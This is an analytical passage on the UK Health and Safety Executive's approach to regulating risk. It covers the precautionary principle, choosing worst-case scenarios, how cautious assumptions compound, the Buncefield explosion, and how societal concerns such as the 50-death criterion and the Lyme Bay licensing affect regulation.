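HSE gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example of a hazard where the severity of the consequences outweighs their probability, but it does not work through the example. A proposal made around 2001 to grow a crop genetically modified to resist insects can illustrate it.

The regulator would first address ignorance by asking ecologists, plant breeders, farmers and doctors what could go wrong, and publishing their answers for others to criticise. *The Precautionary Principle: Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2017), a brief for the European Commission, reports one concern at the time, that insect-resistant plants might escape into wild populations and reduce biodiversity. People also worried about effects on human health.

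The escape of the plants involves all three kinds of uncertainty. How often the crop's pollen fertilises wild relatives is a knowledge uncertainty, which field trials can reduce. Predicting whether the offspring would then displace other plants requires a model of competition in the wild, which ecologists could build in several ways. Whether one small colony survives its first few years may depend on weather and chance, which no one can predict.

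HSE's two routes, analogy and theory, both give good reason to expect harm from a genetically modified insect-resistant crop. The analogy is with plants that spread out of control after people introduced them to new countries. The theory is that the crop passes its resistance to a wild relative, insects eat less of that relative, and it crowds out its neighbours. Reviewers can examine each of these steps, and any one of them might not happen. According to the brief, which cites Morris (2007), critics of European rules argued that organisms posing similar risks escape the same precaution if they do not come from genetic engineering. This is a strong objection to treating the two differently, since a conventionally bred insect-resistant crop could spread in the same way. It suggests that the regulator should look at the trait, whatever method produced it, but it does not show that the modified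 crop is safe.

The uncertainty condition probably holds too if nobody has yet grown the crop outdoors. The regulator then cannot estimate the chance of an escape or the damage it would cause, which places the proposal towards the lower right of HSE's diagram. The condition might not hold for a crop with no wild relatives in Britain, because one of the necessary steps would be missing. The test can therefore settle the question only for a particular crop in a particular place, not for genetic modification as a whole.

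The law fits this case less well. The 1974 Act protects people, and the Science Museum ruling would allow HSE to act on a possibility of danger to them, but the loss of wild plants does not in itself injure anyone. ILGRA's version of the test covers this case more clearly because it includes harm to animals, plants and the environment.

Britain did eventually decide on modified crops case by case, but its process was more political than HSE's procedure. The brief summarises research by Patterson and Gray (2016), who found that the government first saw the crops as a potential new market, since early research had shown no hazards. It changed its position because of public opposition and European policy, and delayed the crops until field trials were complete. A scientific review in 2003 found no evidence for a ban but found gaps in knowledge. Stirling, who took part, recalls that people described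 its report as "neither a red nor a green light". The outcome is consistent with HSE's test, but that is not evidence that anyone used the test to reach it.

### Two ways to get the test wrong

The good-reason condition becomes too easy to meet if a regulator accepts any mechanism that someone can imagine. Suppose a campaigner claims that the modified crop might harm people who walk past the field. No experiment can rule this out completely, but the campaigner has not named a similar hazard or described how the harm would occur.

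The sign of this error is an argument that relies entirely on nobody having disproved it. Such an argument usually applies just as well to an ordinary crop, or to almost anything else. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures* reports that an expert group convened by UNESCO and its commission on the ethics of science concluded that grounds for concern must be "plausible or tenable". Applying that test still takes judgement, because a mechanism that sounds far-fetched to one specialist may be plausible to another. A better defence against the error is to require whoever proposes the mechanism to set out its steps, so that reviewers have something definite to reject.

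The opposite error is to demand proof of harm before taking any precaution. British policy on sheep dips may be an example. In the 1980s farmers treated about 40 million sheep once or twice a year, commonly with organophosphate pesticides. Some who handled the chemicals reported headaches, blurred vision, confusion and memory loss. *The Precautionary Principle* recounts that three official committees advised that there were no proven health risks from low exposure, and that the government did not ban the pesticides.

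HSE's test can be met without proof of a risk. The committees would have had to decide whether the farmers' symptoms, together with what scientists knew about how these pesticides affect the body, gave good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and whether the remaining uncertainty prevented a proper assessment. Meeting both conditions would not necessarily have led to a ban. Patterson and Gray suggest that the government feared farmers would switch to substances that polluted rivers. HSE considers such side effects when it chooses between precautions, but they do not affect whether the principle applies.

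This error shows when officials cite a lack of proof or evidence without saying how hard anyone has looked, as the government did over BSE. HSE accepts that a persistent absence of evidence may mean something, but only after appropriate and thorough efforts to find the harm. A survey of a few dozen farmers over one season could easily miss a slow loss of memory. If a study followed thousands of them for years, with a comparison group and tests that could detect such a loss, a negative result would be a good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

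## Choosing how bad a case to assume

Once HSE has decided that the precautionary principle applies, it still has to choose how much harm to plan for. Under paragraph 93 of R2P2, it constructs credible scenarios of how a hazard could cause harm, and uses them to make assumptions about the likelihood and consequences that it cannot estimate directly. These scenarios range from a "'most likely' worst case" to a "worst case possible", depending on how uncertain the science is. R2P2 does not always require HSE to plan for the worst that could happen, although people often take precaution to mean that.

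HSE does not define either phrase, and the gap between them can be large. For example, at a factory that stores chlorine on the edge of a town, a "most likely" worst case might be a break in the largest pipe on the tank, in ordinary weather, with staff closing a valve after a few minutes. The worst case possible might be the sudden rupture of a full tank at night, with a light wind carrying the gas towards houses. A regulator that planned for the rupture would probably oppose new housing over a much wider area.

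Uncertainty is the only reason HSE gives in paragraph 93 for moving along the range. A firm that wants HSE to assume a milder case therefore has a reason to pay for research. This incentive is weaker where research cannot reduce the uncertainty, for instance where a system is inherently unpredictable.

Even the worst case possible has to be a credible scenario. HSE accepts that an assessment based on scenarios is narrower than a full risk assessment, but thinks this may not matter much if the assessor chooses them carefully "to reflect what could happen in reality". In paragraph 120, HSE reports the argument that worst cases may bear little resemblance to reality, which leads regulators to systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose disproportionate costs. This argument is directed at relying solely on an equal right to protection, so it does not rule out worst cases in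 general. But it is a good reason to ask assessors to justify choosing the far end of the range.

### Filling gaps with cautious assumptions

In paragraph 93, HSE gives the example of a chemical that scientists suspect of causing cancer. HSE assumes that exposure to it will cause cancer, which leads to very strict controls. Taken literally, this assumption is too strong, since even asbestos does not give cancer to everyone who breathes it. HSE presumably means that it regulates the chemical as if it were proven to be a carcinogen.

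The assumption is defensible because wrongly treating a chemical as a carcinogen is much easier to correct than wrongly treating it as harmless. If the chemical turns out to be harmless, employers have wasted money on enclosures and ventilation, but HSE can relax the controls. If workers go unprotected and the chemical does cause cancer, the tumours may appear decades after the exposure, too late for controls to help the people who are ill.

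When HSE puts strict controls on a new hazard because it resembles an existing one, it may also borrow good practice from the older hazard, if the practice transfers directly or HSE can adapt it. This approach is only as cautious as the understanding of the older hazard allows. If nobody has noticed one of the ways the older hazard causes harm, the comparison won't reveal it in the new one either.

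HSE also requires sensitivity analysis, which serves more to check cautious assumptions than to add caution. It shows which pessimistic figures affect the result enough that the assessor must defend them.

### Limits on exposure to chemicals

HSE expresses caution as a number in its limits on chemicals in workplace air. In 2001 Britain had two kinds of limit, and which one applied depended largely on whether the chemical had a threshold, a level of exposure below which it does no harm.

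Where toxicologists could identify a threshold, they started from the exposure at which studies had found no adverse effect and reduced it by safety factors, also called uncertainty factors. According to HSE, their size depended on the quality of the data, the severity of the effect and whether the results came from animals or laboratory tests. This gave an occupational exposure standard, a level at which the risk should be minimal even for someone who breathed the chemical day after day. HSE's advisers used this kind of limit only if good practice could achieve it and if foreseeable brief exposures above it would not cause serious harm.

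For many chemicals that can cause cancer or occupational asthma, scientists cannot reliably identify a threshold below which exposure is safe. These chemicals normally had a maximum exposure limit, which the authorities set at the level that was reasonably practicable in the work activity where exposure was hardest to control. The limit for some of the most dangerous chemicals was therefore based on what industry could achieve rather than on a safe level.

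The caution came from the duties attached to the limit. Employers were not allowed to exceed it and had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. On the tolerability triangle, HSE placed the maximum limit at the boundary between the unacceptable and tolerable regions, and the exposure standard close to or inside the broadly acceptable region.

The Working Group on the Assessment of Toxic Chemicals considered the scientific evidence and chose the uncertainty factors. Where a chemical needed a maximum limit, a separate group, the Advisory Committee on Toxic Substances, recommended the level, taking cost and effort into account. Readers of their recommendations could therefore tell a margin for scientific doubt from a concession to cost. Ministers could not easily have done this with the advice they received on BSE.

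### Hypothetical people

An assessor also has to decide whose risk to assess. HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in some fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. Assessing the risk to every real person would take a lot of work and produce few general conclusions. Using a hypothetical person also lets HSE set controls before anyone has been near the hazard.

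An employer could keep each worker's exposure low by dismissing people after a few months and hiring replacements, while the workplace stayed just as dangerous. The employer gains nothing from this if the assessor assumes that one person works there throughout.

HSE's most cautious examples come from nuclear sites. It describes three people whose ways of life would give them the "highest realistically conceivable doses" of radiation:

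- For radiation from the plant in normal operation, a child who never leaves the nearest house.
- For routine discharges, someone who regularly eats the greatest plausible quantity of the local food most affected by them.
- For an accident, someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout the release, in the weather that produces the greatest exposure.

These people are unusual, but the operator has to justify each one from the nature and surroundings of the plant. HSE also keeps them separate, so it does not have to imagine one person who does all these things. HSE uses the standard of the highest realistic dose in this nuclear example and does not make it a general rule.

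Some of HSE's assumptions about its hypothetical people are not especially cautious. For long-term exposure to chemicals, HSE often assumes a worker in good health who works exactly 40 hours a week. Someone with asthma who works 55 hours might well be at greater risk. HSE tries to deal with this by creating separate hypothetical people for groups that differ, such as pregnant women, and by checking whether the real workforce fits the description. If the controls would not protect the real workers, HSE may require stricter ones.

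### The cautious best estimate

HSE takes a more moderate approach when it advises local councils on proposals to build near chemical plants and fuel depots. In the 1970s it relied mainly on professional judgement and on calculations of how far gas from certain hypothetical releases would spread. It then gave evidence that estimated both the likelihood and the severity of accidents to two public inquiries about the hazardous industries on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. According to *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT* (Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, 1992), this showed that estimating risk could prevent unproductive arguments about the worst possible accident.

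Nussey and colleagues, who worked for HSE, called its later approach a "cautious best estimate". The assessor tries to make every assumption realistic, and overestimates only where a realistic assumption would be hard to justify. Published failure rates for industrial equipment can differ by a factor of ten or more, so the choice between a realistic assumption and an overestimate often matters.

Suppose estimates for a type of tank range from one rupture in 10,000 years of service to one in 100,000. If good records of similar tanks support a figure of one in 50,000, the assessor uses it. If the records are poor, the assessor chooses a figure closer to one in 10,000. An assessor who planned only for the worst case would ignore all these figures and assume the tank ruptures.

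The weakness of the approach is that experts decide how much caution to add, and they may disagree. The calculation also omits some causes of accidents, such as grossly negligent behaviour. In 1988 HSE judged that causes nobody could quantify might make the risk from nuclear power stations up to ten times higher than an assessment of plant failures suggested. Nussey and colleagues claimed only that cautious failure rates offset such omissions "to some extent".

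The appropriate level of caution also depends on the purpose of the estimate. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, explained that an operator looking for the best ways to make its plant safer should use data from its own site where it can, and may aim for a best estimate. HSE generally uses figures that represent the whole industry and leans towards caution, because its planning advice has to remain suitable for some time, and a well-run plant may change hands after people have moved into new houses nearby. HSE also assumes that the site holds all the hazardous material its consent allows, since the operator could bring in that quantity at any time without asking.

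HSE applies a similar standard to plants that are already running. *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, its guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, allows the usual tests for comparing costs and benefits only if the risk analysis uses cautious best estimates. If the worst case could kill many people, or if the uncertainty is large, inspectors expect the operator to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight.

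The worst case also affects how closely HSE examines a site, even when it doesn't determine every control the site needs. Operators of the most hazardous sites must submit safety reports that estimate the deaths and serious injuries from the worst accident. Under HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide*, the depth of HSE's assessment depends on the severity of that accident and on the risk that remains after the operator's precautions.

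### Buncefield and the missing explosion

Cautious figures are little help if the assessor has left out the accident that eventually happens. This was the problem at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. On 11 December 2005 a large tank overflowed with petrol. HSE's *Buncefield investigation* describes how the petrol formed a dense, low-lying cloud of vapour, which spread across the site and neighbouring areas before it ignited. The explosion injured 43 people but killed nobody. It happened at about six on a Sunday morning, when few people were at work nearby. It immediately set twenty storage tanks on fire, and firefighters took several days to put the fire out.

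According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), neither the industry nor its regulators had considered a vapour cloud explosion credible at a site like Buncefield. Emergency plans did not allow for one, or for severe fires in several tanks at once. HSE's advice on land use planning near flammable storage sites would not have covered a violent explosion either.

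HSE's planning method made this omission especially important. For about 650 sites that stored or handled flammable materials, HSE used a simplified approach in which an assessor selected one major fire or explosion and worked out how far away it could expose people to a dangerous dose of heat or blast. HSE based its planning zones on that distance. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board pointed out that the method depended heavily on selecting the right worst case, and criticised the selection as somewhat arbitrary and lacking in transparency.

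HSE was cautious in other parts of its planning assessments. It assumed that a site held the maximum permitted quantity of material, and that the material was the most dangerous substance in its class. These assumptions exaggerated the severity of the accident the assessor had chosen, but did not account for any accident the assessor had ruled out.

Before Buncefield, petrol vapour had exploded after tanks overflowed at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and at Naples in 1985, so an assessor who looked for similar accidents could reasonably have called the scenario credible. An assessor who insisted on a full scientific explanation might still have rejected it. Even seven months after the accident, when the investigation board published its *Buncefield initial report*, it could not explain why the explosion had been so violent. Buncefield suggests that a clear precedent should be enough to make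 a scenario credible, even if nobody can yet model what happened.

HSE changed its planning advice for land around large petrol depots after the accident. It commissioned a review, and HSE's *Revised land use planning arrangements around large scale petroleum depots* set out two options, both of which would restrict development further. HSE reviewed the planning distances and added a Development Proximity Zone, which extends 150 metres from the walls around the tanks that contain spills. Planning authorities normally get HSE's advice through an online tool, but they must send any proposal inside this zone to HSE itself.

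HSE could plan for another explosion without treating it as certain. HSE's *Review of significance of societal risk* concluded that any practicable planning approach for these depots had to be based on risk, explicitly or implicitly. A rule based only on how far a blast could reach would not account for how rarely such blasts happen.

The investigation board wanted HSE to replace the single worst case with quantified risk assessment, which adds together the risks from a range of accidents. This makes the result depend less on which accident is chosen as the worst case, although the board acknowledged that the frequency of rare accidents is highly uncertain. The change would not by itself have prevented the mistake at Buncefield. If the people doing the calculation in 2004 had considered a vapour cloud explosion not credible, they would have left it out of the range too.

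Regulators now view these explosions very differently. *Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP* (2026), from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, describes them as potentially the dominant risk at large petroleum sites, particularly at medium to large distances.

### How caution multiplies

An assessor who includes the right accident can still be too cautious by making a pessimistic assumption at every step. Each assumption may be reasonable on its own, but together they can describe a case much more extreme than anyone intended.

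Suppose rats breathe a solvent at 54 milligrams per cubic metre of air without harm, and an assessor wants to set a limit for workers. People may be more sensitive than rats, the solvent may stay longer in the human body, and the laboratory may have measured the concentration wrongly. The assessor's middle estimate is that each of these doubts makes no difference, but each has a 1 in 20 chance of making the solvent more than three times as harmful as the rat study suggests. Each doubt is therefore a factor with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 3.

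The simplest cautious method is to multiply the three 95th percentiles. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and dividing 54 by 27 gives a limit of 2 milligrams. Although each factor provides 95% confidence, the limit provides much more, because all three factors are unlikely to be so unfavourable at once.

The correct figure depends on how the factors vary. Assume that they are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Multiplying the factors is then the same as adding their logarithms:

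1. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The logarithm of each factor therefore has a standard deviation of ln 3 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.668.
2. When independent quantities are added, their variances add. The standard deviation for all three together is √3 × 0.668, or about 1.157.
3. The 95th percentile of the product is e raised to the power 1.645 × 1.157, which is about 6.7.

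Dividing 54 by 6.7 gives a limit of about 8 milligrams, four times higher than the stacked limit. The stacked factor of 27 is near the 99.8th percentile, so the chance that the true factor exceeds it is about 1 in 450, not 1 in 20. The gap widens quickly as the assessor adds more factors of the same kind:

| Number of factors | 95th percentiles multiplied | True 95th percentile of the product | Percentile of the multiplied figure |
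|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 95 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.7 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 | 99.99 |

With three factors, an assessor who wants 95% confidence overall should set each one at about its 83rd percentile. For more complicated problems, a computer can draw random values for every factor thousands of times and show how the results are distributed. Nussey and colleagues reported in 1992 that some organisations already did this, although it took a lot of computing power at the time.

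Multiplying the 95th percentiles gives the right answer if the factors always rise and fall together. This might be nearly true if the assessor took all three from the same flawed experiment. An assessor who uses the lower figure of 6.7 therefore has to show that the factors are independent.

A stacked estimate may also provide some protection against causes of harm that the assessor has left out. But the amount of protection depends on how many factors are in the calculation, not on how much is missing. A separate allowance for omissions would be clearer, like the one HSE made in 1988 when it suggested that unquantified causes might raise the nuclear risk by up to ten times.

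Stacking also increases what firms have to spend. The gross disproportion test already favours safety, so if the assessor has also exaggerated the risk, the firm pays for the same caution twice. A cautious best estimate reduces this problem because the assessor exaggerates only the figures that are hard to justify.

### Recording the choice

HSE promises to be open about its assumptions, but R2P2 does not specify how an assessor should record the choice of scenario. Outsiders could check that choice only if the record showed which end of the range the assessor used, why, and what evidence would justify changing it.

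As the solvent example shows, readers cannot tell from a list of cautious inputs where the scenario falls in the range. The assessor should state how cautious the final result is, as a percentile if possible, and name any accidents left out. If nobody can calculate a percentile, the assessor can at least describe a milder and a more severe scenario and explain why neither was suitable.

The reasons matter because an estimate can change without anyone becoming safer. HSE's first study of Canvey Island found the risks unacceptable, but a second study about two years later put them roughly twenty times lower. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* explains that the second study took account of proposed safety measures and advances in assessment methods. The safety measures would have protected residents, but the better methods only corrected the earlier estimate. Residents would need to know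 how much of the reduction came from each.

The evidence that would change the choice should be specific enough to recognise. For a suspected carcinogen, it might be a study that follows several thousand exposed workers for 30 years and finds no additional cancers. For a petrol depot in 1980, an assessor might have excluded vapour cloud explosions, and recorded as the reason that engineers expected petrol vapour in the open air to burn without a violent blast. The assessor could have added that a single such explosion after a tank overflowed, anywhere in the world, would reverse the decision. The explosion at Newark would then have put the scenario on the list more than twenty years before Buncefield.

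## Societal concerns as a reason to regulate

Two hazards that kill the same number of people can provoke very different public reactions. Fifty deaths in separate road accidents attract little national attention, but fifty in one train crash may lead to a public inquiry and new laws. HSE considers this difference when deciding how strictly to regulate, so an activity may face strict controls even if the risk to each person is low.

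### Individual concerns, societal concerns and societal risk

In paragraphs 25 to 27 of R2P2, HSE divides the concerns that hazards raise into two categories. Individual concerns are about how a hazard might affect a person, their family and the things they value. People often accept high risks they choose for themselves, but are far less tolerant of risks others impose on them, unless they consider those risks negligible.

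Societal concerns are about hazards whose effects could spread through society. If the harm occurred, it could provoke a social or political response and damage the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. HSE's examples are nuclear power, railway travel and genetic modification.

Societal risk is the part of societal concerns that comes from the possibility of many deaths in a single event. A chemical plant that could kill 100 of its neighbours in one explosion creates societal risk. Employing teenagers in a lead smelter raises societal concerns but little societal risk, because lead would poison them individually rather than in a single event.

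According to HSE, hazards that raise societal concerns often share some of these features:

- They could kill many people at once.
- People find it hard to judge the threat intuitively, often because the hazard is unfamiliar.
- They threaten vulnerable groups, such as children.
- Some people bear most of the risk while others get most of the benefit.
- They leave some of the risk to later generations.

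Familiar hazards that people accept voluntarily, and that harm one person at a time, rarely raise societal concerns. HSE may still regulate them, and gives bungee jumping as an example.

HSE's definition of societal concerns covers damage to institutions as well as public feeling. HSE expected people to lose trust in the firm, the regulator and the government after a disaster, even if the precautions had been very good and the accident very unlikely. A regulator that accepts this reasoning has a reason to prevent disasters besides the deaths they would cause. It also has a less defensible motive to protect itself and ministers from blame.

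### How concern changes a decision

Societal concerns can affect a decision as early as the risk assessment. Under paragraph 94, HSE gives more weight to the consequences of a hazard, relative to their likelihood, if the hazard has features likely to raise societal concerns. Its examples are a threat to future generations and a major explosion in a built-up area.

*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* described an even larger role for societal concerns. Holmes, an HSE official, wrote it in a personal capacity while R2P2 was still a consultation document. In his account, societal concerns helped determine how bad a case HSE assumed, along with uncertainty and whether the harm would be irreversible. The 2001 text mentions only uncertainty in its account of that choice. That version is easier to check because it keeps what could happen separate from how much people would mind.

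Concern also affects the legal form of the controls. In Appendix 2, HSE sets out the order in which it considers them:

1. The general duties in the 1974 Act, together with the general regulations on managing health and safety.
2. Guidance.
3. An Approved Code of Practice.
4. Goal-setting regulations, which state an objective and let firms choose how to meet it.
5. Prescriptive regulations, which specify what firms must do.
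6. Process regulations, which make firms notify HSE of a hazard, submit a safety case or obtain a licence.

HSE moves down this list only when the earlier forms are insufficient, and it treats process regulations as a last resort because they take a lot of resources to run. Societal concerns are among its reasons for moving past each of the first four forms. One hazard can therefore require a licence while another with the same estimated risk is covered by a guidance leaflet.

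At the extreme, HSE can conclude that an activity is unacceptable because the regulator cannot allay societal concerns about it. Under paragraph 146, this can happen even if experts think the available controls are adequate. Most people may believe that firms will not always follow the controls, or they may doubt that anyone should run the risk at all. A regulator can inspect firms to check whether they follow the controls, but inspections cannot settle whether anyone should run the risk. HSE relies on "existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms" rather than opinion polls to establish what society thinks.

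Such findings are rare, partly because HSE can often reassure people by moving to a stricter form of regulation. R2P2's example of an outright ban is the rule against employing anyone under 18 in certain lead work, including smelting and the manufacture of lead-acid batteries. The restrictions began mainly for ethical reasons, and HSE found that people were still concerned when it consulted on new lead regulations in the 1990s. The same regulations exclude women who could become pregnant, but the medical case for excluding them is more direct, because lead is more dangerous to a foetus than to an adult.

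### Lyme Bay and domestic gas

In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Ministers then asked the Health and Safety Commission to consult on licensing commercial providers of activities such as caving, climbing and watersports for young people. According to HSE, the Commission acknowledged in its consultation document that few people had died in these activities, and that the authorities normally reserved licensing for activities that could endanger large numbers of people if badly managed, such as making explosives or running a nuclear plant. The public still supported the proposal, and the licensing regulations came into force in April 1996.

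HSE's statistics on canoeing show one death per 750,000 outings between 1996 and 1999, assuming that 100,000 white-water canoeists each went out 30 times a year. That is about four deaths a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 25,000 for each canoeist. This risk is well below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for risks imposed on the public. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from later years and mostly concern people who had chosen a demanding sport.

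HSE explains the decision by saying society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that help young people to develop by overcoming challenges. This is a better reason than the number of deaths. Parents who send a child on such a trip cannot easily tell whether the instructors are competent, and a licence means someone has checked. But R2P2 gives neither the cost of licensing nor the number of deaths it was likely to prevent, so readers cannot judge how much Britain paid to meet this expectation.

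Gas safety is a less clear example. HSE acted against landlords who skipped safety checks, even though the average risk of 1 in 1,510,000 a year was already broadly acceptable. In a population of about 57 million, that risk amounts to about 38 deaths a year. HSE describes this as a case where societal concerns "override averaged numerical considerations".

However, the average may have been the wrong number to use. If half of these deaths occurred among the 1% of people living in rented homes with neglected heating, that would be 19 deaths a year among 570,000 people, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 30,000 for each tenant. This would be more than 30 times the broadly acceptable level, so HSE would have had good reason to act even if nobody else had been concerned. Lyme Bay is therefore better evidence that concern itself can change a decision.

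### The 50-death criterion

HSE's one general numerical criterion for societal concerns covers only societal risk. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial activity as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years (paragraph 136).

The criterion is useful because limits on individual risk do not depend on how many people could die together. For example, a chemical plant could have ten groups of 50 houses around it, with one resident in each house. A gas release would kill everyone in the group downwind, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. If a release happens once in 4,000 years on average, each resident has a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the limit for members of the public, but the plant still fails the 50-death criterion.

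HSE developed the criterion using FN-curves, which are graphs that show how often an activity might kill at least N people, for each value of N. Analysts can use them to compare industrial accidents with natural disasters, but someone still has to decide where on the graph a risk becomes intolerable. HSE based this limit on the risk from industrial installations on Canvey Island. Parliament discussed the reports on that risk, and ministers judged that it was just tolerable after improvements. An advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for transporting hazardous goods.

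The figure therefore comes from a political judgement about one group of installations, which gives it some democratic authority that a figure calculated by experts would lack. But ministers were deciding about an existing industrial area, where closing plants would have been costly, and they might have tolerated less risk from a new one. Their judgement also depended on risk estimates that had changed greatly between the two Canvey studies.

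HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may be wrong for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It is most suitable where society has some choice about accepting the hazard, such as whether a chemical site should keep operating next to a housing estate. HSE also said in 2001 that some of its criteria for societal risk were under review.

For accidents of other sizes, HSE refers readers to separate work on how to extend the criterion. One simple method is to keep the product of frequency and number of deaths constant, so that the limit for 500 deaths is once in 50,000 years. A public especially averse to large disasters might want a stricter limit.

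The limit applies to each activity separately. If Britain had 100 sites at the limit, an accident of this size would happen about once every 50 years on average. HSE normally counts all the plant that one company controls in one location as a single activity, so neighbouring sites controlled by different companies could each be within the limit even if their combined risk exceeded it.

HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than altering an existing site. It generally advises against a significant housing development if a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death would be more than 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds if the risk would be below 1 in a million. Between these figures, it considers how many people would live there, how vulnerable they would be and how long they would spend at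 risk.

These numbers don't cover the other features that raise concern. The 50-death criterion is the same for 50 schoolchildren as for 50 pensioners, and it excludes harm to later generations. HSE accepts that such differences have no agreed weights.

### Who has to act

Under paragraph 7 of Appendix 3, HSE may require duty holders to take societal concerns into account, but they need only carry out the measures that the authorities have set in regulations and the associated guidance. They do not have to work out for themselves what the public fears and respond to it. Before 1996, for example, a canoeing centre had a general duty to keep its customers reasonably safe. Once the licensing regulations applied, it also had to obtain a licence, but it did not have to judge whether society expected more.

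This arrangement gives firms a definite obligation and makes a public body responsible for interpreting public opinion. Its weakness is that the authorities can be slow to respond when a new hazard causes widespread concern. Until they do, firms must still control the risk to people but have no separate duty to address the concern.

HSE also leaves some concerns to others. People who oppose a new airport may raise safety when they mainly object to losing a view or to their houses falling in value. In such cases HSE may advise that the matter belongs in the wider political system, or it may consider only the safety aspects, as it did with nuclear power, where it assessed the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

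### Alarm, politics and fairness

One objection to regulating because of societal concerns is that public alarm or political pressure could decide where safety money goes. Suppose £20 million could prevent either one death from a hazard in the news or 15 deaths from farm machinery accidents. If a regulator requires the money to be spent on the first because of the news coverage, 14 more people die. Nobody will know who they were, so a campaign on their behalf is unlikely.

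In R2P2, HSE describes how heavy media coverage, public disputes between experts and emotive language can make a risk seem greater to people after an air crash. In paragraph 51, it acknowledges that regulators face pressure to act quickly when people have seen graphic images of harm. It warns against "regulating slavishly" in response, because rules that address "transitory shifts in value preferences" carry heavy penalties.

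HSE does not explain how to recognise a transitory shift. One sensible test is whether the concern lasts. The Lyme Bay regulations took effect more than two years after the deaths and followed a public consultation, which gave people time to reconsider. However, people with strong views are more likely to reply to consultations, which biases the results. Mistakes may also be hard to undo, because HSE aims to maintain or improve safety standards whenever it changes the rules. Although it reviews its decisions partly in light of changes in societal concerns, it can therefore tighten controls when concern rises more easily than it can loosen them when concern fades.

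The best reply to the objection is that public concern is often about something that a count of expected deaths omits. In a 1980 study, summarised in Mansfield's *Gauging Societal Concerns* (2003), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many deaths various activities caused each year. Participants overestimated the small risks and underestimated the large ones, but they ranked the activities in much the same order as experts did. Their estimates were only weakly to moderately related to how concerned they were, so correcting their figures would have left much of the concern in place.

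Some of the other things people care about are clearly relevant to a fair decision. Suppose two factories each cause one death every ten years. At one, the victims are well-paid workers who know the danger and could find other jobs. At the other, they are neighbours who gain nothing from the factory and never agreed to the risk. A regulator that treated the factories alike would ignore who bears the risk and whether they consented to it. In its *Principles of managing risks to the public*, the UK government similarly undertook, where possible, to make those who impose risks responsible for controlling them and, where feasible, to give people a choice about the risks that affect them.

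Trust also matters for a practical reason, because people cannot test a new chemical or inspect a reactor themselves and so depend on regulators. If they stop believing the regulator, they may ignore sound warnings as well as false reassurance. Holmes argued that HSE would win public trust only if its decisions reflected society's values and it was open about how it made them.

Unequal risks, lack of consent and danger to children are reasons to give a hazard more weight even when nobody is protesting. Unfamiliarity is a less clear reason. It may indicate that scientists know little about a hazard, but HSE already allows for that through precaution, so adding weight for public concern would count the same uncertainty twice. If scientists understand the hazard well and only the public finds it unfamiliar, better information may be more suitable than stricter controls.

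### Measuring concern

To make these distinctions, a regulator has to find out what people are concerned about and how strongly they feel. HSE commissioned researchers at AEA Technology and its subsidiary Risk Solutions to see whether they could model both. The researchers considered measures such as newspaper column inches, but they could not find suitable data for many of the factors, and coverage would not exist for issues that were still emerging. Mansfield describes the spreadsheet model they built instead.

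A group of people discusses an issue and scores it from 1 to 7 on 26 characteristics, such as whether the harm is treatable, whether experts disagree and whether the managers have a poor record. The model combines these scores on the assumption that societal concern needs three conditions:

- People feel unable to make an informed choice to avoid or control the risk.
- Enough people feel that they, their peers or their values are at risk.
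- The hazard has some worrying characteristic, such as dread, unfairness or a lack of trust.

The result is an overall score from 1 to 7 and separate scores for six factors: lack of choice, the level of societal risk, dread, inequity, distrust of the information and distrust of the managers. The separate scores are more useful. Mansfield gives two issues with overall scores of 5.22 and 5.20, but dread contributed more to the first and distrust of the information more to the second. A regulator might respond to the second by commissioning research or asking independent experts to check the evidence, which would do less to reduce dread.

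The evidence that the model measures public concern accurately is weak. The researchers compared it with some of Slovic's results, but a main test was a one-day workshop where three groups of HSE staff scored 11 issues, including asbestos, stress, railway collisions and adventure activities. These scores were then compared with an initial intuitive ranking. Agreement would show that the model can reproduce such judgements, but HSE staff may not share the public's concerns. Mansfield was cautious about the overall score and thought the main benefit came from discussing and scoring the characteristics. He also left open how much weight concern should have relative to technical estimates of risk.

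HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) brought a similar exercise into guidance for the whole of central government. It recommends that officials assess public concern alongside an expert assessment of the risk, using six indicators:

| Indicator | What tends to increase concern |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | The risk is new to people |
| Understanding | People or experts are unsure how the harm would happen |
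| Equity | The harm falls unfairly on one group |
| Fear | The harm is horrific, widespread or irreversible |
| Control | People cannot control the risk themselves |
| Trust | People distrust those who manage the risk for them |

The Treasury distinguishes valid concerns from those the evidence does not support and those that arise because there is little evidence either way. It recommends interviews, focus groups, surveys and public meetings to understand these concerns. In 2002, the National Radiological Protection Board held one such meeting in Birmingham about the electromagnetic fields around power lines, and used what it learned in its recommendations on limiting exposure.

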